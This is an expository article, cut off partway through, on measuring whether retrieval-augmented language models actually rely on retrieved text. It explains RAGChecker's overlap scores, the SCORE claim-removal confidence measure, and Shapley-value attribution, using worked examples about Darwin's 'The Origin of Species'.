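# Measuring a Language Model's Use of Retrieved Evidence by Removing One Claim at a Time

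## What it means for a model to use retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and a language model answers a question with those documents in its prompt. The fetched text in the prompt is called the retrieved context. The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined two kinds of memory. One is parametric knowledge, which a model learns in training and stores in its numerical weights. The other is a collection of text outside the model, which people can read, correct and replace with a newer one as the world changes. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used one of the simplest versions of RAG, which searches Wikipedia and adds the result to the question in the prompt.

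Much of the appeal of retrieval is that readers can check the passage a system retrieved, whereas they can't look up a fact in billions of weights. However, the model may not have drawn its answer from the passage, in which case the check is much less useful.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) includes the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" Suppose a RAG system searches for the answer and finds pages that contain three claims, where a claim is a single self-contained factual statement.

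- **The author claim:** Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*.
- **The publisher claim:** John Murray published *The Origin of Species* in London in 1859.
- **The Wallace claim:** Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the idea of natural selection independently of Darwin.

The model correctly answers "Charles Darwin", but the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the author claim in the prompt. Darwin and his book appear throughout the text that large models train on, so a model would very likely have given the same answer with no retrieved context.

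### Token probabilities and fixed answers

The probabilities behind the answer are one place to look for a clue. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". After "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities and assigns 0.77 to "the". The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

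An answer works the same way. If the answer consists of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and the prompt holds a context $C$ and a question $Q$, then

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid C,Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the context, the question and the part of the answer already written, so changing the context may change every factor.

When a model generates text, it selects a token, adds it to the prompt and continues from there. It may therefore produce a different answer from the one an evaluator wants to score across several contexts. Teacher forcing prevents this by supplying the answer's tokens. To score "Charles Darwin", the evaluator reads the probability of "Charles", appends "Charles" to the prompt whether or not the model would have chosen it, and then reads the probability of "Darwin". The technique began as a way of training neural networks.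 Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar parlour game, which they name after the computer scientist Claude Shannon. A player guesses a hidden passage word by word and hears the correct word after each guess.

The scored answer can therefore come from anywhere, including a different model. The probability is also for a specific wording, so it can understate how confident the model is in the underlying fact. For example, a model might put 0.60 on starting its answer with "Charles" and 0.35 on starting with "Darwin". It would then be nearly certain that the author was Darwin, but would give the exact answer "Charles Darwin" a probability of at most 0.60.

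### Relevance, support and cause

People who say that a model "used" a passage may mean any of three things, and the example pulls them apart.

A passage is relevant if it bears on the question. All three claims are relevant, since each concerns the book or the theory in it. A passage supports the answer if accepting the passage would give someone reason to accept the answer. Only the author claim does this. The publisher claim is about the right book but does not identify its author.

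The passage may also have caused the answer, meaning that without it the model would have answered differently or would have been less likely to give the same answer. Support is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. If a model answers "Charles Darwin" from parametric knowledge, the retrieved passage supports the answer but did not affect it. If a weaker model misreads the Wallace claim and answers "Alfred Russel Wallace", that claim caused the answer even though no retrieved claim supports it. A passage can even cause an answer without being relevant. If someone has planted the instruction "always answer Thomas Huxley" in a retrieved page and the model follows it, that instruction alone explains the answer, though it is neither relevant nor supporting.

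The accepted terms for the last two properties come from Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution links a statement to sources that support it, while contributive attribution links it to sources that helped produce it. A corroborative evaluator, $v_{corr}(z,s)$, equals 1 if the source $s$ corroborates the piece of output $z$, and 0 otherwise. "Corroborates" may mean that $s$ contains the same words, that $z$ is a fair paraphrase of something in $s$, or that $z$ follows logically from $s$. A contributive evaluator, $v^{M}_{cont}(z,s)$, returns a number between 0 and 1 for the importance of $s$ to the output.

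The superscript $M$ stands for the model, and the corroborative function has no such superscript. If two models both answer "Charles Darwin", the author claim corroborates both answers equally, but it may have contributed to only one of them. Comparing the answer with the source cannot show which one, because the texts are the same in both cases.

Worledge and colleagues' contributive definition compares a model trained with a document to the same model trained without it. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to the prompt, where deleting a sentence takes one more run of the model instead of another round of training. They also said that if a model misinterprets a passage, a contributive method should identify that passage. If the model answers from what it learned in training, the method should identify nothing in the context.

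Whether a passage influenced an answer or merely supports it matters in practice because many RAG systems attach citations to their answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, distinguish a correct citation, whose passage supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose passage also influenced it. They altered facts in the retrieved passages, asked the questions again, and estimated that between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims, depending on the model, came from parametric knowledge. A model that answers from memory tends to cite a passage that agrees with what it has written, so checking that the two agree usually won't reveal that the passage had no influence.

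### Counting claims that reappear

Support is much easier to check than cause, and one widely cited measure of "context utilization" rests on it. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, built a set of diagnostic scores for RAG systems, and researchers have kept using it: *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) relies on it to compare systems. RAGChecker needs a reference answer that is known to be right. A language model splits this reference answer into claims. A second step then tests, for each claim, whether the retrieved text entails it and whether the system's response entails it. Context utilization is the ratio

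$$\frac{\text{reference claims found in both the retrieved text and the response}}{\text{reference claims found in the retrieved text}}.$$

The count includes only retrieved claims that are also in the reference answer. In the Darwin example, the reference answer contains one claim, that Charles Darwin wrote the book. The retrieved text and the response both contain it, so the ratio is 1/1, or 100%. The publisher and Wallace claims are rightly excluded, since a good answer doesn't need them.

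A model that ignored all retrieved text would also score 100% for utilization on this question, because it could answer "Charles Darwin" when asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* from parametric knowledge alone.

RAGChecker includes a self-knowledge score, which is the share of claims in the response that are correct and that no retrieved passage contains. The score therefore counts parametric knowledge only where the search failed to find the same fact. In the Darwin example, a retrieved passage contains the claim about the author, so the answer's self-knowledge score is zero even if the model could have produced that claim without retrieval.

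Ru and colleagues tested eight systems, pairing two search methods with four models, on 4,162 questions. GPT-4's self-knowledge score was 3.4% with the weaker search method and 1.4% with the stronger one, though GPT-4 presumably knew the same facts in both cases. The stronger method found 83.5% of the reference claims, compared with 74.0% for the weaker one, and a fact GPT-4 already knew could no longer count as self-knowledge once the search found it. At least part of the drop therefore comes from how self-knowledge is counted.

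The opposite fault also occurs. When the model misread the Wallace claim and named Wallace as the author, its answer was wrong and no retrieved passage entailed it. RAGChecker therefore classifies the answer as a hallucination, a category that Ru and colleagues reserve for errors the model generates by itself, even though this error came directly from the context.

The measure is still useful to developers. Context utilization ranged from 54.9% to 61.4% across the eight systems, so roughly two in five of the correct claims retrieved were missing from the response. If an answer includes facts that no model could have seen in training, such as the contents of last week's staff memo, that is good evidence that they came from the context. Context utilization also rose from 59.2% to 63.7% when Ru and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for better use of the context. The model may have taken more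 from the retrieved text, but it may also have given fuller answers, since any additional correct claim that is also in the retrieved text raises the ratio.

RAGChecker's agreement with human judges also doesn't show whether it measures a model's use of retrieved text. Annotators compared 280 pairs of responses, and their overall preferences correlated with RAGChecker's at 0.62, not far below the 0.70 correlation between one annotator and another. But the annotators were judging correctness, completeness and overall quality, and weren't asked where the answers came from.

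*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating answers about natural hazards, makes the same objection to overlap, that a model may produce the matching claims from parametric knowledge. Its replacement measure, also called context utilization, is based on how removing claims from the context affects the answer.

### Erasing part of the input

John Stuart Mill called this old idea the method of difference. If two situations are alike in every respect but one and their outcomes differ, that respect is the cause of the difference, or part of the cause. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found the same reasoning in 26 methods for explaining machine-learning models' outputs. They distinguish the methods by three choices: how to remove a piece of the input, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to turn the changes into a score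 for each piece.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives an early example from image recognition. It tested whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on the surroundings by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball" when the ball was still showing.

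Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same with words. They deleted a word from a film review and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct sentiment label. Some deletions made the correct label more probable. For example, one negative review called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and the model gave the negative label a higher probability after "revelatory" was deleted. Li and colleagues interpreted such words as confusing the model. They could be fairly confident of this because they tracked the probability of the correct label. If they had tracked the model's predicted label instead, a rise after deletion would have shown only that the prediction had become more probable, whether or not it was correct.

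In the same experiments, a single numerical component in one set of word representations dominated nearly every task, and erasing it greatly reduced performance. When Li and colleagues removed that component and retrained the model, another became dominant. After they removed both and retrained the model again, performance did not fall. Erasure had correctly identified what the trained model depended on, but it had not shown that the information was unavailable elsewhere.

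By 2024, researchers were often studying long prompts full of retrieved documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided the context into pieces, usually sentences, deleted some of them, and recomputed the probability of the model's original response. Their method, ContextCite, estimates each sentence's effect from many random deletions. They compared it with leave-one-out, a more direct method that removes one piece at a time and requires a separate run of the model for each. Deleting a statement from a prompt changes the input less than covering part of a photograph with a grey square, because the shortened prompt is still an ordinary prompt.

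Shomee and colleagues apply leave-one-out to claims. They measure answer confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a fixed answer, and interpret a larger drop as greater reliance on the missing claim. For someone checking an answer, however, a model relies on a piece of context if changing that context would change the answer. Confidence can drop without the answer changing. For example, if the probability of "Charles" is 0.95 with all three claims in the prompt and 0.90 without the author claim, the claim has had an effect, but the model would still answer "Charles Darwin".

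Worledge and colleagues noticed the same gap for training data. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", information is lost. If removing it changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters", no information is lost, although the probability of the original wording may have fallen sharply. A score based on probabilities can show a large effect in both cases. A drop in confidence after a claim is removed therefore does not settle whether the model relied on that claim.

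## How the claim-removal score is computed

Shomee and colleagues built SCORE for questions such as how an ice storm might damage a particular county's buildings and coastal defences. Reference answers are scarce in this field, so their context utilization score (CU) needs only the question, the retrieved text and the answer. The method has seven steps.

1. A search system retrieves documents for the question. In SCORE, these are the five best-matching abstracts from a collection of about 600,000 climate-related records.
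2. The generator, which is the model that writes the answer, receives the question and the documents and produces an answer. SCORE uses GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.
3. A language model lists the unique claims in the same documents. SCORE uses GPT-4o for this as well.
4. The evaluator fixes the answer, so that every later step scores exactly the same words.
5. A scoring model receives the question and the full list of claims. The evaluator obtains the probability of each answer token by teacher forcing and combines these probabilities into one number, the answer confidence.
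6. The evaluator deletes one claim from the list, measures the answer confidence again, puts the claim back, and repeats this for every other claim.
7. The evaluator subtracts each of these confidences from the confidence with all claims, and averages the differences.

GPT-4o and Gemini don't reveal the probabilities that step 5 needs, so SCORE uses smaller open models for the scoring.

Scoring a list of 40 claims takes 41 runs of the scoring model, one with all the claims and one for each deletion. Each run takes fairly little compute because the answer already exists and the model doesn't have to generate it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), whose *AttriBoT* is a set of shortcuts for leave-one-out, point out that about half of this computation is repeated. Prompts that start with the same text need the same computation until they diverge, so storing those intermediate results roughly halves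 the compute without changing the scores.

### Answer confidence

As before, $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the answer's tokens and $Q$ is the question, but $C$ is now the list of claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$. The answer confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$f(C)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\right).$$

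The two forms are equal, but the second is safer to compute because the product of several hundred probabilities can be too small for a computer to store.

Suppose a scoring model is given all three claims about *The Origin of Species* and assigns "Charles" a probability of 0.26, because the answer could also begin with "Darwin" or "It was". It then assigns "Darwin" a probability of 0.96. The product is about 0.25, and its square root, 0.50, is the answer confidence.

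Taking the root removes most of the penalty for length. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is about 0.00003, but the geometric mean is still 0.9. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses the same formula as a general confidence score. It also uses teacher forcing, but counts only the tokens in the answer field of a structured response.

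That restriction is sensible because the geometric mean gives every token equal weight. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) notes that one unusual word can lower the score of an otherwise probable answer. For example, an answer with nine tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.001 has a confidence of 0.46. SCORE prompts the generator to end its answer with a percentage confidence and a short explanation. If these stay in the fixed answer, each of their tokens counts as much as a token that names a hazard or a place.

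In a long answer, the same averaging can hide a large effect on one token. If deleting a claim cuts one token's probability to a hundredth of its former value and leaves the others unchanged, the answer's confidence falls by 90% if it has two tokens, but by only 2.3% if it has 200.

One remedy is to score each sentence of the answer separately. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tried this on three sets of RAG answers in which some sentences had no support in the retrieved text. Bouke compared each sentence's token probabilities with and without that text, expecting those of unsupported sentences to change least. Scoring by sentence raised AUROC by 0.033 to 0.071 over scoring whole answers. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.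 The comparison somewhat favours sentence scoring, since a single score for a whole answer can't separate its supported sentences from its unsupported ones. Sentence scoring may still suit SCORE, because its answers list several points and a claim may well bear on only one of them.

### Absolute and relative drops

Let $C\setminus\{c_j\}$ be the list without claim $c_j$. The absolute drop for that claim is

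$$\Delta_j=f(C)-f(C\setminus\{c_j\}),$$

and the relative drop divides this by the confidence with all claims:

$$\delta_j=\frac{\Delta_j}{f(C)}=1-\frac{f(C\setminus\{c_j\})}{f(C)}.$$

The context utilization score is the average over all $m$ claims, in either form:

$$CU=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_j,\qquad CU_{rel}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\delta_j.$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so an absolute drop lies between −1 and 1. A relative drop is below 1, or 100%, but has no lower limit, because confidence that starts close to zero can increase many times over. The two averages have the same ranges as the drops.

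In the Darwin example, the confidence with all three claims is 0.50. Suppose it falls to 0.40 without the author claim, stays at 0.50 without the publisher claim, and rises to 0.53 without the Wallace claim.

| Claim removed | Confidence without it | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Publisher | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Wallace | 0.53 | −0.03 | −6% |
| Average (CU) | | 0.023 | 4.7% |

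The author claim made "Charles Darwin" more probable, the publisher claim made no difference, and the Wallace claim made the answer slightly less probable. Shomee and colleagues interpret a negative drop, like the Wallace claim's, as a sign that the claim is distracting or harmful.

Absolute and relative drops rank the claims for one answer in the same order, because each absolute drop is the relative drop multiplied by the same number, $f(C)$, which is 0.50 here. The two forms can give different rankings when drops are compared between answers.

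Suppose another generator answers the same question with "Old Darwin penned it". The fact is right but the wording is odd, so the confidence is only 0.05 with all claims, and it falls to 0.04 without the author claim. The absolute drop from removing that claim is 0.01, a tenth of what it was for the plain answer, but the relative drop is still 20%.

Absolute and relative drops can even rank two claims in opposite orders. If removing a claim took the plain answer from 0.50 to 0.47, the absolute drop would be 0.03, three times the drop from removing the author claim for the odd answer. The relative drop would be only 6%, compared with 20% for the author claim.

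The relative form is usually better for comparing answers. An answer with a confidence of 0.05 can't lose more than 0.05, however much it depends on a claim, so an absolute score partly measures how predictable the wording was. If odd wording multiplies the confidence by the same factor with and without the claim, that factor cancels out of the relative drop. Shomee and colleagues report both forms and find the relative one easier to interpret.

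The relative form has weaknesses too. A change of 0.01 counts as 20% when the confidence is 0.05, so small disturbances look large when the answer is improbable. The relative form also treats rises and falls unequally. The relative drop is 50% when deleting a claim halves the confidence and −100% when deleting it doubles the confidence, so in an average, one claim of the second kind cancels two of the first.

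### Log-probability drops

Most other studies that remove pieces of the context measure the fall in log-probability instead. This might look like a different score, but it contains the same information about each claim. Taking the logarithm of the answer confidence gives the average log-probability per token, so the per-token drop for claim $c_j$ is

$$L_j=\ln f(C)-\ln f(C\setminus\{c_j\})=-\ln\frac{f(C\setminus\{c_j\})}{f(C)}=-\ln(1-\delta_j).$$

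The last step uses the definition of the relative drop, by which the ratio of the two confidences is $1-\delta_j$. Because $-\ln(1-\delta_j)$ increases with $\delta_j$, both measures rank the claims of one answer identically. In the Darwin example, the per-token log-probability drops are 0.223 for the author claim, 0 for the publisher claim and −0.058 for the Wallace claim. Small log-probability drops are close to the relative drops, since $-\ln(1-\delta) \approx \delta$ when $\delta$ is near zero.

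The logarithm also restores the symmetry between rises and falls, since halving the confidence gives 0.69 and doubling it gives −0.69. As a result, the two measures can rank answers differently when averaged over claims, even though they rank the claims within each answer the same way. Suppose one answer has two claims with relative drops of 50% and −50%, and another has two claims with relative drops of 5% each. The second answer has the higher relative CU (5% against 0%), but the first has the higher average log-probability drop (0.144 against 0.051).

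Cohen-Wang and colleagues, and *AttriBoT* by Liu and colleagues, use the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the per-token figure multiplied by the number of tokens. This doesn't change the ranking within an answer either, but it greatly changes the scale. Shomee and colleagues found average relative drops of between 1% and 2%. A relative drop of 2% makes a 200-token answer about 57 times less probable as a whole.

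The methods differ most in how they handle negative drops. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, measure the per-token drop for each retrieved document, set negative values to zero, and rescale the rest into shares of the total. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same treatment of whole-answer drops. In the Darwin example, the author claim would get a share of 100% and the other two would get nothing. It would still get 100% if removing it lowered the confidence only from 0.50 to 0.499, as long as neither of the other drops was positive. Shares therefore show which piece mattered most but not whether any piece mattered much. SCORE keeps the size of each drop and includes negative drops in the average, so they offset positive ones.

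All of these methods delete text, and Bouke notes that this shortens the prompt and moves everything after the deletion, so a model may react to those changes as well as to the missing information. Liu and colleagues, in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, checked this by replacing documents with neutral text of the same length instead of deleting them. They counted how many of the known answers appeared in the top-ranked documents. Deletion beat a random ranking by 0.144 and replacement beat it by 0.134, so the shift in position doesn't seem to have produced the result. Deleting one short claim moves the text much less than deleting a document, although the effect of the claim itself may be smaller too.

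### The entropy variant

Shomee and colleagues also tried measuring confidence by what they call token-level predictive entropy. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At position $i$ of the answer it is

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}P(v\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\,\ln P(v\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the model's vocabulary. It is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token and highest if every token is equally likely. Averaging over the positions gives one number for the answer.

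High entropy means low confidence, so removing a useful claim raises the entropy, and the sign of the drop has to be reversed. The range also changes, because average entropy can be well above 1.

A more serious difference is that the entropy at a position doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, as *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes in passing. Suppose that, with the author claim in the prompt, a model gives "Charles", the right first word, a probability of 0.9 and "Alfred" 0.1. Without the claim, the two probabilities swap, but the entropy at that position is 0.33 both times. This is a bad failure for a score that is supposed to detect whether a claim supported a particular answer.

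Papers define "predictive entropy" differently. *LProp* (2026) uses the term only for an average over many sampled answers and calls the quantity above "token entropy". *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) uses "average predictive entropy" for the average negative log-probability of the answer's own tokens, which equals $-\ln f(C)$ and would rank claims exactly as the geometric mean does. Shomee and colleagues almost certainly mean the spread over possible tokens, because their two measures gave clearly different results. They found the geometric mean more consistent and used it for their main scores.

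### What a good list of claims requires

If the extraction step misses the author claim, the evaluator never removes it, so it gets no score however much the generator relied on it. Errors in the list of extracted claims can also distort the scores of the claims on it.

SCORE prompts GPT-4o for unique, non-redundant factual propositions. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), which presents a system that splits sentences into claims for fact-checking, gives more detailed criteria. Each claim should make one assertion. Together, the claims should be faithful to the source and keep every name, date and number in it, without near-duplicates. CREDENCE also checks whether each claim makes sense by itself.

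These requirements matter at least as much for claim removal as for fact-checking. If a list item were "Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and John Murray published it", deleting it would remove two facts at once, and either could have caused the drop. If the extractor misstated the Wallace claim as saying that he co-wrote the book, the score would measure the effect of a statement that the generator never saw.

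Claims that can't stand alone cause a subtler problem. Tran and colleagues use a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. A model splits it correctly into two claims, but the second begins "He received the Nobel Prize". CREDENCE flags the pronoun and replaces it with Einstein's name. Without that repair, deleting the claim about relativity would leave "He" without a referent, and the drop would include the damage to the claim about the prize.

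Near-duplicates have the opposite effect, because deleting one leaves the other in place and the confidence may hardly change. CREDENCE looks for them by turning each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If two vectors have a similarity of 0.92 or more, where 1 means they point in the same direction, it removes one of the claims. This can drop a fact from the list of claims, because two claims that report different facts, such as "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution", can reach about 0.94.

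The requirements can also conflict. Tran and colleagues give the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." Splitting it produces a claim about the database that includes the time and a claim about the website that doesn't. Adding the time to the second claim makes it complete but repeats a detail, and the duplicate check is unlikely to catch the repetition.

The split also loses the original sentence's statement that the crash caused the outage. CREDENCE's prompt instructs the model to split "A because B" into A and B. This may be fine for checking facts one at a time, but many of SCORE's questions are about how damage to one system spreads to another, and a good answer to those depends on causal links. An extractor could add the link as a separate claim, but that claim would overlap with the other two.

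Splitting also has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, divide "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" by state, then note that one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Their criteria require that the source entail the claims, that the claims cover all the checkable information in the source, and that each claim be understandable alone, but they do not include atomicity. The stopping point matters for SCORE because CU is an average over however many claims the extractor produces.

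Metropolitansky and Larson also show that a claim can look complete even though it has lost important context. From a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, an extractor might take "John Smith supports government regulations", but Smith may oppose regulation in other areas. Similarly, a finding about ice jams in the Midwest could lose its region and appear relevant to a question about South Carolina.

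How often extractors get this right depends heavily on the text and on how the claims are judged. Tran and colleagues ran four models on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and 1,000 news items, then automatically checked the results for compound claims, missing details and duplicates. Even after repairs, 82% to 88% of the Wikipedia sentences and 60% to 75% of the news items passed all three checks. Results were much worse in *Peerify* (2026), where a language model judged claims that three systems had extracted from scientific peer reviews. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.45 for making a single assertion and from 0.33 to 0.52 for being self-contained. The judge was probably stricter than CREDENCE's grammar rules, and peer reviews are full of phrases like "the method" and "Figure 1". SCORE uses scientific abstracts, which are also dense, so assuming that their claim lists are nearly flawless would be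 risky.

### A list instead of the documents

In SCORE, the generator (GPT-4o or Gemini) answered from five whole abstracts. The evaluator then measured how probable that answer was for a model given only the question and a list of claims. Even if the list is perfect, the drop in probability from removing a claim is therefore measured with input the generator never had.

If two abstracts both report that freeze-thaw cycles damage buildings, the fact should appear only once in the list of unique claims, so deleting that claim removes the fact altogether. Deleting one of the abstracts would leave the fact in the other. Deleting claims is therefore better than deleting abstracts for testing whether an answer depends on a fact, but worse for finding out which document the fact came from.

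The list of claims also omits information that shaped the answer. One of SCORE's published examples, an answer about ice storms in Richland, South Carolina, opens by addressing the reader as a wastewater treatment specialist, a detail from a user profile that the generator received with the question. Later it gives the title of a paper on ice jams in the Midwest, presumably copied from a retrieved record. A list of factual claims would contain neither. Unless the evaluator adds the profile and the titles to the scoring prompt, the model will assign those words a low probability both before and after any claim is removed. This lowers the answer confidence, which shrinks the absolute drops. The words also add tokens that no claim affects, which shrinks the relative drops.

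Shomee and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt. For the scoring models they later used, answers that were more probable given the full abstracts were usually also more probable given the claims. This is good evidence that the lists preserve much of what makes an answer likely, but weaker evidence about the drops, because the same answers can be probable under both prompts even when different claims make them probable.

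## What the mathematics implies about overlapping, joint and averaged claims

SCORE measures the drop from removing one claim while every other claim stays in the prompt, so the result depends on what the other claims contain. Several consequences follow from the formula alone and hold for any model.

### Duplicates and joint evidence

Suppose the list for the Darwin question contains both "Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*" and "*The Origin of Species* is a book by Charles Darwin". A scoring model's confidence in the answer is 0.2 with neither claim and 0.6 with either one or both. Removing either claim leaves the other in place, so the confidence stays at 0.6 and the drop is 0. Removing both would lower the confidence to 0.2, so the pair added 0.4, but the context utilization score (CU) for these two claims is 0.

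A list of unique claims shouldn't contain a pair this obvious, but partial overlap is harder to avoid. "Darwin's publisher, John Murray, brought out *The Origin of Species* in 1859" is a separate fact that belongs on the list, but a model could also work out the author from it. Parametric knowledge has the same effect as another copy of the claim that the evaluator can't delete.

The opposite problem arises when an answer needs two claims together. One question in HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one document, is which artist worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. The answer is Steven Wilson. Suppose one claim covers Wilson's work with King Crimson, another covers his 2011 album, and the rest describe musicians who meet only one of the two conditions. The confidence in "Steven Wilson" might be 0.6 with both Wilson claims and 0.2 with one or neither.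 Removing either claim lowers the confidence by the full 0.4.

| Claims in the prompt | Confidence, duplicates | Confidence, joint evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First only | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second only | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Drop for each claim** | **0** | **0.4** |
| **Sum of the two drops** | **0** | **0.8** |
| **Gain from the pair** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

The drops would add up to the gain if each claim raised the confidence by 0.2 whether or not the other was present. Instead, they add up to zero in one case and twice the gain in the other.

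Shomee and colleagues present claim removal as a way to distinguish necessary evidence from context that is merely consistent with the answer, ignored or distracting. This works well for the Wilson claims because the answer needs both. With the duplicates, the answer needs the fact, but either statement of it is enough, so each statement gets the same score as a claim that the model ignored.

### Sharing the gain with the Shapley value

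Game theory has a standard answer to the question of how to divide a joint gain. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for players who earn something together, and it applies equally well to claims that raise a model's confidence together. Put the claims in some order, add them to the prompt one at a time, and record how much each one raises the confidence when it arrives. The Shapley value of a claim is its average contribution over all possible orders:

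$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{c_j\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is the set of claims already in the prompt when $c_j$ is added, $|S|$ is the number of claims in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those claims come before $c_j$.

Two claims can be added in only two orders. With the duplicates, whichever claim is added first contributes 0.4 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. With the joint evidence, the first claim added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.4, so each again gets 0.2.

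Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- The values add up to the total gain.
- Two sources that contribute equally to every subset of the others get equal values.
- A source that never changes anything gets zero.
- If the gain is the sum of two separate measures, each source's value is the sum of its values under the two.

Leave-one-out meets the last three conditions and fails the first.

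The Shapley value therefore shares the gain fairly, but 0.2 and 0.2 could describe either pair. To see where the difference went, it helps to split the gain in another way. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, describe a quantity called the Harsanyi dividend, which is the gain that a set of sentences produces beyond what the smaller sets inside it produce. For a pair of claims $a$ and $b$, it is

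$$f(\{a,b\})-f(\{a\})-f(\{b\})+f(\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty list. This is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4 for the duplicates and 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.4 for the joint evidence. A negative dividend means that the claims overlap, and a positive one means that they work together.

Each claim also has its own dividend, the amount it adds to an empty list, which is 0.4 for each duplicate and 0 for each Wilson claim. A claim's leave-one-out score is the sum of the full dividends of every set it belongs to, which gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for a duplicate and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 for a Wilson claim. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the set, which gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for a duplicate and 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 for a Wilson claim. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses this dividend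 form of the Shapley value to divide credit among AI agents that work on a task together.

To tell whether claims overlap or cooperate, an evaluator therefore needs the dividend itself. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which compares search methods rather than claims, reports Shapley values and a separate interaction term for each pair. The interaction term reverses the sign convention above, with positive values for redundancy and negative values for cooperation.

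The number of pairs grows quickly, to 780 for a list of 40 claims, and removing claims in pairs can still miss some effects. If a fact appears three times, deleting any two copies leaves the third, so removing any pair of them appears to have no effect.

A check that needs fewer runs compares how much confidence falls when the evaluator removes a claim from the full list with how much it rises when the evaluator adds that claim to an empty list. The fall and rise are 0 and 0.4 for each duplicate, and 0.4 and 0 for each Wilson claim. The check works for any number of copies, and for 40 claims it takes 82 runs, twice as many as leave-one-out.

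However, the shortcut fails when duplication and joint evidence occur together. Suppose the list contains two copies of the claim that Wilson worked with King Crimson and one claim that he released the album. Removing one copy changes nothing because the other remains. Adding one copy to an empty list also changes nothing because the album claim is missing. Both numbers are therefore 0, even though the answer depends on the King Crimson claim. The Shapley values, which take longer to calculate, are about 0.07 for each copy and 0.27 for the album claim.

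A claim's Shapley value also shrinks as more claims repeat it. Ten claims that state the same fact would split the gain of 0.4 and get 0.04 each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), which is about paying people whose documents are used in a summary, treats this as an advantage because contributors earn more for supplying something new. It suits a measure of reliance less well, because each copy of the fact that decided the answer could score below a minor claim that appears only once.

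### Fitting a model to random deletions

Calculating exact Shapley values for 40 claims would mean scoring every possible subset of the list, which is about a trillion runs. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs far fewer because it fits a simple formula to its random deletions. It works in four steps:

1. Keep or delete each sentence of the context at random, with equal probability.
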